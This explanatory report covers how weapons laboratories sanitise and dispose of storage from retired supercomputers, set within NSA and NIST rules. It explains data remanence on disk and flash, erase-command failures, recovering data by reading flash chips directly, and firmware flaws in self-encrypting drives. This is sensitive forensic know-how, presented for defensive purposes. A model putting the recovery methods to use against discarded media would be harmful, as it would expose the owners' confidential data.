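Hughes and Coughlin considered destruction incomplete if any piece was larger than a single block of data, which was about 0.2 mm (1/125 of an inch) long on the drives of their time. NSA's limit is 2 mm, ten times that length. A modern block holds 4,096 bytes rather than 512 and is about 0.5 mm long, so a 2 mm fragment still contains several whole blocks from each track that crosses it.

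The 0.8 gigabytes is in many separate pieces, however. If the disk has 2 million bits per inch along each track and 500,000 tracks per inch, the fragment has about 39,000 short lengths of track, each with 12 to 16 kilobytes in complete blocks. The next part of the same file is on a fragment that was adjacent before the disk was destroyed and is now somewhere in the debris. A large simulation result would be split across many fragments, and only a small file could survive whole.

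To read a fragment, an analyst would have to clean it, find which way the tracks run and map the magnetization. Each bit is about 13 nanometres long and 50 wide, close to the limit of what a magnetic force microscope can resolve. Gutmann gave 2 to 10 minutes for a single image. If each image covered a square 10 micrometres across, one side of the fragment would need 40,000 images and between eight weeks and nine months of continuous work. His timings come from a period when bits were far larger, so the work would probably take longer, though several microscopes could share it.

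The analyst would then have to turn the images into data. For a master's thesis at San Diego, *Data Reconstruction from a Hard Disk Drive using Magnetic Force Microscopy*, Kanekal (2013) processed images from a specially prepared modern disk and passed them through a simulation of a drive's reading circuits to estimate the recorded bits. An analyst with an unfamiliar disk would also have to work out the drive's error correction and scrambling, then decide which file each 16-kilobyte piece belonged to. If the laboratory had encrypted the data, the analyst would recover only ciphertext.

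A spin stand, a laboratory machine that rotates a bare platter under its own head, can read a whole platter much faster than a microscope can. *Processing of Ex-Situ Acquired Signals from Magnetic Disks*, a University of Maryland dissertation, develops ways to image and reconstruct data with one. The method works on platters from commercial drives, but not on bent platters or fragments. The main benefit of deforming a disk is probably that an adversary then has to use the microscope, even if the degausser has failed.

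Cutting a 3.5-inch platter into 2 mm squares yields about 1,350 fragments. A drive with seven platters would produce more than 9,000, and Sierra's disks together would produce about 180 million. Once staff had mixed the debris, someone looking for a particular file would have very little idea where to start. The odds of finding any weapons data at all would be better, but each fragment would take months to examine under a microscope and might contain nothing of interest.

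Many commercial shredders produce strips a few inches long instead. A strip of platter one inch by three holds up to 375 gigabytes on each side, nearly 500 times as much as the 2 mm square, and could hold up to 750 consecutive kilobytes from one track, enough for many complete files. The cost of microscopy is probably enough protection for ordinary business records. For classified disks, NSA accepts any hard drive shredder to deform the platters, but only after degaussing, when the size of the pieces no longer matters.

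Tape is easier to destroy securely than disk because its bits are much larger. An LTO-9 cartridge, a common modern type, holds 18 terabytes on about a kilometre of half-inch tape. A 2 mm square of that tape holds about 5.5 megabytes, less than a hundredth as much as the same area of disk. Tape's coercivity is also around half that of a modern disk, so a degausser strong enough for disks is more than strong enough for tape. NSA doesn't ask staff to cut up tape after degaussing it. The number of cartridges is the harder problem, since an archive with hundreds of petabytes would fill more than 10,000 LTO-9 cartridges, and older cartridges hold less.

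## Destroying flash storage, and whether erasing the key is enough

A retired supercomputer's flash memory, whether in SSDs or in small chips on its circuit boards, needs different treatment from its hard disks and tape. Degaussing doesn't erase flash, and overwriting is less reliable than on a hard disk because flash devices rarely write new data in the same physical location as the old.

### How flash holds data

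A flash cell is a transistor with an insulated layer that can trap electrons. To write to the cell, the chip applies a high voltage that forces electrons through the insulation, and most of them stay there for years without power. The trapped charge raises the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and the chip reads the cell by testing that voltage. If the chip distinguishes two levels of charge, each cell holds one bit. The densest current chips distinguish 16 levels, so each cell holds four bits.

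Flash chips write data one page at a time but can erase it only in blocks of many pages. Writing turns 1s into 0s, and only erasing the whole block turns them back. To change a page, the drive's controller therefore writes the new version elsewhere and updates its map of where data is stored. The old version remains on the chip until the controller erases that block to reuse it. The controller also moves data around so that blocks wear out at similar rates, a process called wear levelling, and this creates further copies.

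In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) put 1,000 small files on an SSD, took it apart and searched the chips. They found up to 16 stale copies of some files.

Drives need spare flash to work this way, and users can't address it. The SSDs that Wei and colleagues tested had between 6 and 25 percent more flash than their advertised capacity. At 25 percent, one of Sierra's 1.6-terabyte SSDs would have 400 gigabytes that users couldn't address, more than the 320 gigabytes of memory in its node. In principle, a full copy of that memory could survive there after someone had overwritten every address on the drive.

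A magnetic field exerts no force on a charge that isn't moving, so a degausser leaves the trapped electrons where they are. Its changing field does induce currents in the chip's metal wiring, and Wei and colleagues thought these currents might wreck the chip. They put seven flash chips through a degausser that NSA had evaluated for hard disks, at up to 14,000 gauss, and all the data survived.

### Reading the chips directly

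Wei and colleagues tested what data remained on SSDs after erasure, without relying on the drives' own reports. They filled each drive with a recognisable 88-byte pattern, repeated five times in every 512-byte sector, that included a serial number and a checksum. After erasing the drive, they removed its flash chips, read them on a custom circuit board and counted the remaining patterns. The board cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200 and take only moderate skill.

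They tested the built-in erase command on 12 drives, which they labelled A to L:

| Drives | Result of the built-in erase command |
|---|---|
| A, J, K, L | Not supported (three of these were USB devices) |
| B | Reported success but erased nothing |
| C, D | Worked only if the firmware had recently been reset |
| E | Encrypted, so the result could not be checked |
| F, G, H, I | Worked |

Three of the seven drives included in the results had a faulty erase command. Drives C and D correctly reported that the erasure had failed. Drive B was more alarming because it reported success, so a technician would have recorded the drive as erased when anyone could still open its files.

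The four successes are a little less certain than they look, because the paper elsewhere lists three of them among the drives that encrypt, whose contents are hard to interpret. The researchers may have counted them because an erase that blanks the chips would still be visible on such a drive.

Two complete overwriting passes were usually enough, but Drive A still had about a gigabyte of old data after 20 passes. On Drive C, a four-pass Defense Department method left one pattern behind when the researchers had first filled the drive in random order. A random-order pass took up to 140 hours on some drives.

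Wei and colleagues tried 13 published methods of erasing a single file, and none worked every time. Gutmann's 35-pass overwrite left up to 4.3 percent of the file on an SSD and 72 percent on a USB drive. Overwriting an SSD's free space 100 times still left at least 79 percent of the deleted data. Laboratories can face this problem well before decommissioning. If somebody saves a classified file on an unclassified SSD by mistake, staff can't rely on overwriting that file and may have to give up the whole drive.

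### Erase commands on newer drives

These drives are about 15 years old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models. Sierra's SSDs used NVMe, a newer standard for connecting flash drives, and there appears to be no public test of NVMe drives as thorough as the 2011 one.

The erase commands have improved. *How do you securely erase data on an NVMe SSD?*, from NVM Express, the industry group that maintains the standard, describes two. "Format" can replace the drive's encryption key or physically erase the flash. "Sanitize" can do the same, but it also removes leftover data from the drive's internal queues and restarts by itself if someone resets the drive partway through. Geldman and Hatfield, engineers at the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, write that sanitize covers everything that is, was or could be user data. That should include the spare flash an overwrite misses.

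Owners still have to pick the right command, and their drives have to support it. *Is the Data Really Gone?*, from the storage industry association SNIA, groups NVMe's format command with simple overwriting and warns that physical copies of the data may survive it. *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support*, where users post the capabilities their drives report, includes a 4-terabyte Lexar model that can sanitize by erasing blocks but not by erasing its key.

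Flash soldered to circuit boards often follows a different standard, eMMC. *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) explains that eMMC's ordinary erase command allows the device to delete data later or not at all. A later "secure erase" command required immediate deletion, but newer versions of the standard replaced it with an ordinary erase followed by "sanitize". Sanitize clears only areas no longer marked as in use, so a technician who skipped the erase would leave the live files intact.

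Checking the result is also difficult. Flash drives store error-correcting codes with the data, and according to SNIA (2024), a block erase or key erase can make those codes invalid. The drive then returns an error instead of its contents, so the owner can't tell what is on the chips. A recent addition to the NVMe standard lets the owner read the flash after a sanitize operation despite these errors. This would probably have exposed Drive B. But the reads still go through the drive's own firmware, which the 2011 researchers bypassed.

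Even a correct erase may leave traces of data that a laboratory could recover, because an erased cell's voltage can depend slightly on what the cell held before. Industry engineers told Wei and colleagues that one erasure was probably enough for cells that store more than one bit, which need tighter voltage control. Researchers have since recovered some data from modern flash after a block erase, so the engineers' assurance now looks weaker.

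### NSA's rule for solid-state devices

NSA does not accept any erase command as a way to sanitize flash storage. Staff must either disintegrate the device in a machine on the agency's list for solid-state media or burn it at more than 500°C.

An older edition of the NSA list limits particles to four square millimetres of chip, with no edge longer than 2 mm. The June 2019 edition has the same 2 mm limit (NSA, 2019). To get a machine listed, a manufacturer has to show that it can run for an hour and destroy at least 100 assorted devices (NSA, 2020). The machine may jam up to three times, provided the operator can clear each jam within five minutes. At the minimum rate, destroying the 4,320 SSDs in Sierra's compute nodes would take about 43 hours, which is short compared with Sierra's seven years of service.

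NSA tests a machine only on the kinds of device its manufacturer says it can destroy, and it treats circuit boards and SSDs as separate kinds. A laboratory that wants to grind whole boards, to avoid searching them for small flash chips, needs a machine approved for boards. With some machines, staff must first remove batteries and other parts. Grinding chips releases toxic dust and gases, so NSA requires a sealed path to the debris bin and a fine filter on the exhaust.

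Burning works differently on flash than on disks. Silicon melts at about 1,414°C, so a chip can come out of a 500°C furnace in one piece. But heat also helps trapped electrons escape. Engineers commonly estimate how long a cell keeps its charge as

*t* = *A* × e^(*E*/*kT*)

where *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *E* is the energy an electron needs to escape (about 1.1 electronvolts is a usual figure) and *A* depends on the chip. Manufacturers guarantee that new flash will keep data for at least ten years, according to Wei and colleagues. If that applies at 40°C, the formula gives about a hundredth of a second at 500°C. Nobody should take the exact number seriously so far outside the range in which engineers test chips, but even if it is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the charge is gone within ten seconds of the chip getting that hot.

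### How much data fits on a flash fragment

A 2 mm square of hard disk platter holds about 0.8 gigabytes on each side. Flash now packs in much more. Recent chips store around 20 gigabits per square millimetre, so a fragment of the maximum size holds

4 mm² × 20 gigabits per mm² = 80 gigabits, or 10 gigabytes.

Manufacturers also stack chips, sometimes 16 in a package about a millimetre thick. If a disintegrator cut through such a stack without separating the layers, a single fragment could hold 160 gigabytes, or 10 gigabytes per layer. In 2019, when the best chips stored about 6 gigabits per square millimetre, the same calculation gave 3 gigabytes per layer. The amount of data each layer can hold in a fragment of the permitted size has therefore more than tripled, while the size limit has not changed.

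Mixing the debris helps less than it does with disks because there are fewer pieces to mix. A 2-terabyte SSD made of these chips would leave its data in about 200 full-size fragments, compared with more than 9,000 for a seven-platter disk. Staff can make up for this by grinding many drives together.

Reading a flash fragment would be extremely hard, probably harder than reading a piece of platter. A microscope can scan a platter's passive surface, but a flash chip needs long wires to select and read its cells, and the disintegrator cuts those wires. An analyst would have to expose the cells, which sit in columns running through hundreds of layers, and measure a tiny charge in each without disturbing it. The controller will also have scrambled the data and spread large files over several chips. A 2 mm limit probably still protects well against today's techniques, but that protection now depends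 on how hard flash is to read rather than on how little data each piece holds.

Very small chips may be a bigger worry than SSDs. Some of the memory chips that hold a board's settings are less than 2 mm across without their plastic packaging, so one could pass through an approved machine intact and still working. It would hold only a few kilobytes of configuration and perhaps a password, so the loss would be minor. Where even that is unacceptable, incineration is the better method.

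Livermore reportedly reduced Sierra's flash to powder. If that description is accurate, the laboratory went further than the published limit requires.

### How cryptographic erase works

Destroying the key takes a different approach, since it leaves all the data in place but unreadable. Many SSDs and hard disks are self-encrypting, which means that they encrypt everything they store and the user can't turn this off. In a typical design, the process runs as follows:

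1. The drive generates a random number, called the media encryption key, and encrypts all incoming data with it.
2. The drive encrypts the media key with another key, called the key-encrypting key, and stores only the encrypted version. The key-encrypting key may come from a user's password or from a server elsewhere on the site.
3. At start-up, the drive receives the key-encrypting key, recovers the media key and keeps it in volatile memory while the power is on.
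4. To erase the data, the owner destroys every copy of the media key, or every copy of the key-encrypting key that protects it. A drive that is going back into use then generates a new media key.

If *P* is the data, *M* the media key and *K* the key-encrypting key, the drive contains

*C* = Encrypt(*M*, *P*) and *W* = Encrypt(*K*, *M*).

The data is encrypted with a data key, which is itself encrypted with a second key. Anyone with the second key can decrypt the data key and use it to decrypt the data. Destroying either the second key or the encrypted data key prevents this, but neither helps if an unencrypted copy of the data key survives somewhere.

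Without the key, an attacker would have to guess it. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Even if El Capitan could test one key with each of its 2.79 billion billion operations a second, which greatly overstates how fast it could test them, it would need nearly two trillion years on average to find the right one. Most self-encrypting drives use 256-bit keys, which would take 2¹²⁸ times as long. An attacker would have a much better chance by exploiting a weak random number generator or finding a stray copy of the key.

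### NIST's conditions

NIST classes cryptographic erase as a way to purge a device, the grade that should defeat a well-equipped laboratory. In its July 2025 draft of Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2, NIST recommends considering it when:

- the owner encrypted all the sensitive data before storing any of them on the device;
- the owner knows where on the device the keys are and can sanitize those areas;
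- the process destroys all copies of the keys that encrypted the data, and can destroy any keys that wrap them; and
- the drive has a clear command for the purpose.

The draft rules out erasing the key if the device held sensitive data before anyone turned on encryption, or if nobody knows whether it did. On an SSD, that earlier data could still be in a stale page, unencrypted. Federal agencies must also use encryption modules that have passed the government's FIPS 140 tests.

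Keys held outside the drive need more care, because a copy in a backup or left with a third party could unlock the drive years later. NIST advised against relying on key erasure in such cases unless the organisation is highly confident in how and where it stored and managed those copies. It was also wary of encryption software that runs on the computer, because this often leaves keys in ordinary files. According to NIST (2025), the final guide widens the types of key that owners may use for key erasure and clarifies when externally managed keys could be acceptable. It also refers owners to an international standard for wiping keys.

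That last point matters more on flash than elsewhere. If a drive stores its encrypted media key in the same wear-levelled flash as its other data, old copies of the key can remain after the erase command, just as old copies of a file can.

### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

In *Self-Encrypting Deception*, Meijer and van Gastel (2019) reverse-engineered the firmware of popular SSDs from Crucial and Samsung and found this problem in one of them, the Samsung 840 EVO. The drive stored its key information in wear-levelled flash, so an owner who set a password might think the media key was protected while an older, unprotected copy remained on the chips.

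The better-known finding was that several drives did not use the password to encrypt the media key. The firmware only checked whether the password was correct and, if so, unlocked the data, so someone who modified the firmware could skip the check.

This second flaw is only partly an argument against cryptographic erase, though people often cite it as one. It exposes the data on a lost or stolen drive that still holds its key. If the drive really destroys its media key, it doesn't matter how poorly the password protected that key. But destroying only the key-encrypting key, as NIST's definition allows, would achieve nothing on a drive like this, because the media key was never protected by it.

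These were consumer products, and an enterprise drive with a tested encryption module should be better, but it is hard for a laboratory to tell the difference. Wei and colleagues thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers who had botched simple erase commands would wipe keys properly. They also noted that dismantling an encrypted drive can't show whether a copy of the key survives, because the chips contain what looks like random data either way. They preferred a hybrid method called SAFE, in which the drive wipes its keys and then erases every block. An inspector can then at least check the chips to confirm that the blocks are blank.

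### Why NIST and NSA disagree

NSA's manual has no provision for sanitizing a drive by erasing its encryption key. The drive still works after the key is destroyed, so it doesn't meet the agency's definition of sanitization, however strong the encryption was. The manual doesn't explain the reasoning.

NSA evidently accepts encryption as part of the protection for a drive in use, but not as a reason to release the drive. Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization*, a white paper from a maker of secure drives, notes that the company's products are on the agency's list of approved components for encrypting stored classified data. An organisation can recall, update or re-encrypt a drive it still owns, but whoever buys one from a recycler can keep the encrypted data indefinitely and wait for a flaw to be found.

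This argument is unusually strong for weapons data, which may stay secret for many decades. Quantum computers are the most obvious future threat, but they are less serious here than in other uses of encryption. The best-known quantum method of searching for a key needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, so a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Old ciphertext seems more likely to become readable because of a mistake in how a particular drive generated or stored its keys.

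The two agencies also serve different customers. NIST's guide does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve its use. Civilian agencies benefit from reusing storage media and may find a small residual risk acceptable. NIST adds that key erasure may be the only method available for cloud storage, because customers have no physical access to the drives.

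NIST is the stricter of the two about cutting up storage media. Its draft advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because storage keeps getting denser and its materials harder. BitRaser describes the final version the same way, though it sells erasure software and so gains from doubts about shredders. NIST lists disintegration separately and does not apply the warning to it, but its definition requires that almost nothing recognisable be left of the device. It is unclear whether a 2 mm piece of a memory chip would meet that definition. The growth in flash density partly supports NIST's concern.

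Cigent wants NSA to change its manual. Its software scans every block of its own drives after an erase and displays any that still contain data. The company says it anonymously hired several data-recovery firms to attack erased drives, and that none recovered any user data, even after removing the chips. That is encouraging, but Cigent has an interest in the result, and a foreign intelligence service might recover data that commercial firms can't. Cigent also acknowledges that an erase is more likely to fail on a drive near the end of its life, and many of the drives in a retired supercomputer are in that condition.

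Cigent's advice for such drives is close to NSA's practice. The company recommends verified erasure for a drive that will stay within the organisation, but says that an owner who is decommissioning a drive should erase it, verify the result and then destroy it. Under that advice, drives from a supercomputer being disposed of would still go to the disintegrator, even though Cigent is the vendor that most wants the rule changed.

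Reuse is a weak argument for erasing the key here. An SSD has little life left after seven years of storing checkpoints, and a weapons laboratory would be reluctant to sell it even if the manual allowed it. Speed is a stronger argument, because destroying a key takes less than a second, but a laboratory with months to dismantle a machine can usually spare the hours needed for an overwrite.

### Erasing keys before destruction

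In a classified system, key erasure is best used as an extra step before the drives leave their racks. NIST similarly suggests that an owner erase the key on the spot and then send the device to a sanitization facility. This step doesn't count toward sanitization under NSA's process, but nothing in the process prohibits it.

Erasing the key protects the drives when they are easiest to lose. Between the rack and the disintegrator, thousands of small, valuable and identical-looking devices pass through several people's hands. Someone who steals one after the key is erased gets only ciphertext. So does someone who steals a HAMR drive on its way to a distant furnace, or picks a 10-gigabyte fragment out of the debris.

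Encryption also helps with drives that have failed. A dead drive can't be overwritten or carry out an erase command, but if it depended on a key from a server, the laboratory can destroy that key without touching the drive. This works only if the drive couldn't decrypt its data without that key, so the flaw that Meijer and van Gastel found would defeat it.

The risk of a drive going missing before destruction can't simply be multiplied by the risk of key erasure failing, because erase failures don't occur at random. If they did, and one drive in 1,000 went missing while erasure failed on one in 100, only one in 100,000 would be both missing and readable. A machine with 4,320 SSDs would then have about a 4 percent chance of losing any readable drives. But in the 2011 tests, the failures came from bugs in particular models, and a supercomputer's nodes normally all have the same model. If the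 command doesn't work on one drive, it probably doesn't work on any of them, and every missing drive is readable. A laboratory can reduce this risk cheaply by erasing a few drives of each model early on and having a specialist read the chips.

Key erasure cannot be undone, so it has to wait until users have copied the data they need. After that, any remaining copies of the keys could still be used to decrypt the data. If a server managed the keys, its drives and backup tapes belong on the list of media to destroy.

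## Tracking the drives, checking the work and disposing of the remains

To retire a machine like Sierra, a laboratory has to move about 19,000 disks and more than 4,000 SSDs from the racks to the right equipment, such as a degausser or disintegrator, and be able to show afterwards that none went anywhere else. The record of who held each device along the way is its chain of custody.

### The path of one drive

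The weapons laboratories don't publish their own sequence. Energy Department rules, auditors' complaints and NSA's manual together suggest something like this:

1. **Record.** A technician scans the drive's serial number and notes its make, model and place in the rack.
2. **Remove.** The technician pulls the drive and puts it straight into a locked bin, and a second person confirms the count.
3. **Store and move.** The bin stays in a vault or other secure room until people with the right clearance take it to the destruction equipment.
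4. **Destroy.** One person checks the serial number again and runs the machine while another watches.
5. **Certify.** Both sign a certificate that gives the serial number, the method and the date.
6. **Reconcile.** Someone who did neither job compares the certificates with the list from the racks.
7. **Declassify.** The owner reviews the evidence and decides that the remains are unclassified.
8. **Release.** The scrap goes for recycling or burial.

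The record-keeping follows a 2005 Energy Department manual. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Excessing of Computers Used for Unclassified Controlled Information* (2007), sites had to document each device's serial number, make and model, the reason for treating it and the procedure they used. Route Fifty's *Energy, NNSA disagree over security practices* (2006) lists four of the department's further rules for classified drives, which auditors applied to Sandia: keep an audit trail, destroy each drive on the day it leaves the site, get the department's approval for any off-site facility, and have a suitably cleared person destroy the drives.

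The Defense Department has a similar checklist for its own sites, which STIG Viewer's *Classified Destruction* (2026) reproduces. Inspectors check that obsolete classified equipment stays locked up until disposal and that the site can protect it in transit. A site with no destruction equipment can arrange to take its media to NSA or another part of the Defense Department. The checklist dates from June 2026 but still cites NSA's December 2020 manual, so a site that followed that manual could miss the newer rule on HAMR drives.

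Reconciliation has to cover the machine's whole life, because drives fail and leave it for years before the end. The two sides of this sum should match:

drives installed at the start + replacements fitted = failed drives destroyed + failed drives in storage + drives removed at the end

If they differ by one, either a drive is missing or the records are wrong, and staff can't tell which until they have looked.

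Staff have to match serial numbers as well as totals, because an unrelated drive could replace a missing one without changing the count. If they typed the numbers by hand and got one in 1,000 wrong, a file system with 32,000 drives would have about 32 errors in the removal list and another 32 in the certificates. Each error would look like one missing drive and one unexpected drive. Scanning bar codes avoids most typing errors, but a drive's label can have more than one number, so staff could still record the wrong one.

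Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm ran into that problem in 2017, when it hired a moving company to dispose of 61 servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US brokers, described the case in its order *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022). The first certificate covered the servers but did not identify their 244 hard drives, although the firm's standards required it. The second listed serial numbers that did not match the firm's records, because each drive had several serial numbers and the two companies had written down different ones. By then the drives no longer existed, so the firm had to ask the manufacturers to confirm that the numbers on the certificate belonged to its equipment. A trial run with one drive of each model would have caught the mismatch.

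Taking a drive apart also makes it harder to track. Sandia National Laboratories' *Media Sanitization* (2012) describes how the labs' New Mexico site processed hard drives from used electronics. Staff removed each drive, overwrote it seven times, dismantled it, degaussed the platters and then shredded them. Using three treatments gives good protection against any one of them failing. But the serial number is normally on the case and a bare platter has nothing to scan, so staff can only count platters after dismantling the drives.

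### Checking a sample and counting everything

The Energy Department's 2008 manual required a second person to check at least 5 percent of purged media. Whether that is enough depends on what the check is meant to find. If *k* drives in a large batch have escaped treatment, the chance that a 5 percent sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^*k*

If staff check a random 5 percent of the drives, they have a 5 percent chance of finding a single untreated drive. The chance of finding at least one rises to about half if 14 drives are untreated and to 95 percent if about 60 are. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a weak degausser, which would affect every drive, but it will probably miss a single drive that somebody put in the wrong bin. To find that drive, staff have to account for every serial number.

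A witness can confirm that a drive went into a shredder, but watching a degausser proves little because the drive looks the same afterwards. This was the underlying issue in a 2006 dispute between the Energy Department's inspector general and NNSA. The inspector general found that Sandia had degaussed its classified drives but had not destroyed them as policy required, and had broken all four of the rules on tracking and destruction. According to Route Fifty, the department's chief information officer agreed. Michael Kane, an associate administrator of NNSA, disagreed, replying that once staff had degaussed the drives, "they are no longer classified" and nobody had to account for them.

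Kane's point about the physics was reasonable, since a properly degaussed disk contains no readable data. But his position depends on every drive having been degaussed, and a laboratory establishes that by tracking them. If staff stop tracking drives at the degausser, an untreated drive that gets mixed in with the treated ones can leave the site with them. NSA's current manual is closer to the inspector general's position, since it does not allow a drive to be released after degaussing alone.

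### How long it takes

The disposal of Oak Ridge's unclassified Alpine file system is the best public guide to the pace of this work. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, staff removed its 32,494 drives by hand, one at a time, and took them in locked bins to a secure location. A technician from a local firm then fed them into a mobile shredder that could destroy one drive every 10 seconds and, in theory, up to 3,500 a day.

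At 10 seconds each, the drives needed about 90 hours of shredding. At 3,500 drives a day, that would take a little over nine days, although that rate requires feeding the machine for nearly ten hours without a pause. The firm also shredded about 10,000 drives from other systems, which brings the minimum to about 12 days. The whole job took just under two months in the summer of 2024.

The shredder must have been idle most of the time, probably because people couldn't supply drives fast enough. If it takes two minutes to find a drive, log it, pull it out and put it in a bin, 42,500 drives would take about 1,400 hours, or about two months for four people. This is only a plausible explanation, because the facility doesn't say how large the crew was or what set the pace.

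Oak Ridge had done a similar job in 2019, when it retired a file system called Atlas:

| | Atlas, 2019 | Alpine and other systems, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | About 20,000 | About 42,500 |
| Who did the work | Laboratory staff | Laboratory staff and an outside firm |
| Time | 9 months | Under 2 months |
| Drives per working day | About 105 | At least 1,000 |

Staff presumably had to remove Atlas's drives by hand too, but at the Alpine rate they would have finished in about a month, so manual removal can't explain why Atlas took so long. The method of destruction may have been slower, or employees may have had to fit the work around their other duties. The facility credits the improvement to hiring the outside firm and says the second job also cost far less. The experience persuaded the laboratory that it should have its own shredder.

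At these two rates, Sierra's disks would take between four weeks and nearly nine months. A classified job would probably be towards the slower end. The deformers on NSA's list can take up to 30 seconds a drive, or about 160 hours for 19,000 drives, and each drive has to go through a degausser first.

The pace also affects security, because a drive is easiest to steal when it is out of the rack and still readable. The average number of drives in that state is the number removed each day multiplied by the days each one waits to be destroyed. If a crew removes 1,000 a day, about 1,000 are loose at any time if they are destroyed within a day, and about 10,000 if they wait ten working days. A laboratory with a slow degausser would do better to leave drives in their racks until it is ready for them. That is harder when the floor space is needed for something else, as it was when Livermore retired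 Sequoia.

Overwriting in the racks would not have erased all of Alpine's drives. Tom's Hardware's *ORNL shreds 250 petabytes of disk drives from the Summit supercomputer* reports that the drives had been failing at an unacceptable rate in Alpine's last years, so a fair number probably could not be overwritten.

### Lead in the debris

Shredded electronics can count as hazardous waste, mainly because of the lead in older solder. US regulators decide with a leaching test that imitates conditions in a landfill. A laboratory shreds the material until it passes through a 9.5 mm sieve, tumbles it for about 18 hours in 20 times its weight of weak acid, and measures the dissolved metals. The limit for lead is 5 milligrams per litre. A 100-gram sample in about two litres of acid therefore fails if 10 milligrams of lead dissolve, which is the amount in about 27 milligrams of traditional solder (about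 37 percent lead).

Sandia ran this test on unclassified media in 2014. Gonzales and Stockham (2016), in *Hard Drive Sampling Events*, report that staff collected hard drives, phones, laptops, memory cards, USB sticks and memory boards, shredded them and took two 100-gram samples of each type. Handheld organisers, flash drives and memory boards failed the test for lead.

Sandia's waste managers thought two samples were too few to settle the matter for hard drives, so in 2016 the team shredded 53 desktop drives and 41 laptop drives and took at least ten samples of the desktop drives and four of the laptop drives. All passed comfortably, with lead at 0.5 for desktop drives and 0.1 for laptop drives. These figures are presumably in milligrams per litre, which would make them a tenth and a fiftieth of the limit. Gonzales and Stockham partly credit federal purchasing rules, which had steered Sandia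 towards equipment with fewer hazardous materials since 2007. Hard drives are also mostly aluminium and steel, which dilute any solder.

That second explanation matters for a retired supercomputer because staff may have to remove the disks' circuit boards in case they contain flash. Separated boards contain far more solder per kilogram than whole drives, so they could fail a test that the whole drives passed. Results from drives made between 2000 and 2012 may also not apply to newer ones.

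Sandia had not tested solid-state drives by 2016 and had to manage them as hazardous waste until it had evidence that they weren't. Shredding the drives to NSA's 2 mm limit probably doesn't help them pass the test, because finer particles expose more surface to the acid than the 9.5 mm pieces used in the test.

### Recycling and burial

Recycling avoids much of this trouble. Federal hazardous-waste rules exempt shredded circuit boards on their way to a recycler if the containers don't leak and the boards have no mercury switches, mercury relays, nickel-cadmium batteries or lithium batteries. This is another good reason to remove the batteries first, as Livermore did with Sierra.

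At Oak Ridge, a conveyor carried the shredded drives into a bin, and the laboratory sent the metal through its own recycling programme and kept the proceeds. Recyclers usually pull the steel out of mixed scrap with magnets, then use a changing magnetic field to throw the aluminium clear of the belt. Smelters recover copper and precious metals from the circuit boards.

Sandia National Laboratories dismantled drives to recover the neodymium magnets that move the heads. Shredding tends to break up these magnets and scatter them through the steel. Dismantling takes much more labour, though, and for tens of thousands of drives the value of the magnets is unlikely to cover the cost. Sandia also sent retired supercomputers away for refurbishment or recovery of their materials, and in April 2012 it gave 1,358 computers, all without hard drives, to New Mexico schools.

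Gonzales and Stockham also describe Sandia's plans to bury classified drives instead of destroying them, which would avoid most of these steps. The drives would go to the classified disposal cell at the Nevada National Security Site, a guarded stretch of desert where the government used to test nuclear weapons. Because the hard drives had passed the leaching test, Sandia no longer had to seal them in a protective casing first, as it would for hazardous waste.

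Burial is simple and requires no decision to declassify anything. But data on an intact disk may last as long as the disk does, so burial protects it only if guards stay at the site for as long as weapon designs remain secret. Drives with sensitive unclassified data had to be incinerated in front of a witness, because nobody had approved burial for them. Sandia had a large backlog and wanted permission to bury these drives too. The reviewers had already refused to let it use them as filler among the classified drives.

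### Losing count

The best-known loss of classified drives at a weapons laboratory happened in a vault, not during disposal. In 2000 Los Alamos could not find two hard drives, each about the size of a pack of cards, belonging to an emergency team trained to disarm nuclear devices. They held information that could have helped someone design a weapon. Former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton reviewed the case for the President in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000). They report that staff noticed the drives were gone on 7 May, but senior managers did not hear until 1 June. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside their vault but inside the secure area. They may have been missing since January.

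The rules required a report of missing drives within eight hours. Some employees argued that the drives did not count as missing until someone had checked that another laboratory hadn't borrowed them for an exercise. That check took until 30 May, though it would have taken only a minute with a sign-out sheet. Baker and Hamilton suggested introducing sign-out procedures, bar codes and encryption, and ending the "zero tolerance" policy, which they thought made people afraid to report mistakes. The FBI investigated for seven months and found no evidence of espionage, according to IT World Canada, but it never established who was responsible.

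Four years later, on 7 July 2004, Los Alamos staff reported two classified disks missing. A week later a laser partly blinded a student, and on 16 July the director suspended nearly all of the laboratory's work. The Energy Department then halted work with similar classified media at its other sites until they had counted theirs. Investigators eventually concluded that the missing disks had never existed. The Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005) says that someone had recorded bar codes for two disks that were never made, and that the FBI agreed with this finding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adds in a footnote that employees later falsified the inventory to hide the error.

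The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, and NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) concludes that neither figure is accurate, because the laboratory never tracked the time people spent on the shutdown. Safety problems were a large part of the reason for it, so the whole cost can't be attributed to the two bar codes. The halt at the department's other sites was only about the disks and cost a reported $13.2 million. NNSA also cut the University of California's fee for running Los Alamos from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million.

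The simple remedy is to create an inventory number only when someone has the object in hand. Los Alamos also reduced the number of items it had to count. By March 2005 it had destroyed about 15,000 pieces of classified removable media, more than two fifths of its stock, and moved the other 20,000 or so into 20 staffed vaults.

A third case from Los Alamos also happened during disposal, though it involved a weapon-related object rather than a drive. In 2007 the laboratory prepared shipping papers, with detailed photographs and dimensions, for a classified item going to Nevada. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms*, it was going there for disposal. The container left with something else inside, and nobody noticed until December 2012, when Los Alamos employees in Nevada compared the contents with the papers.

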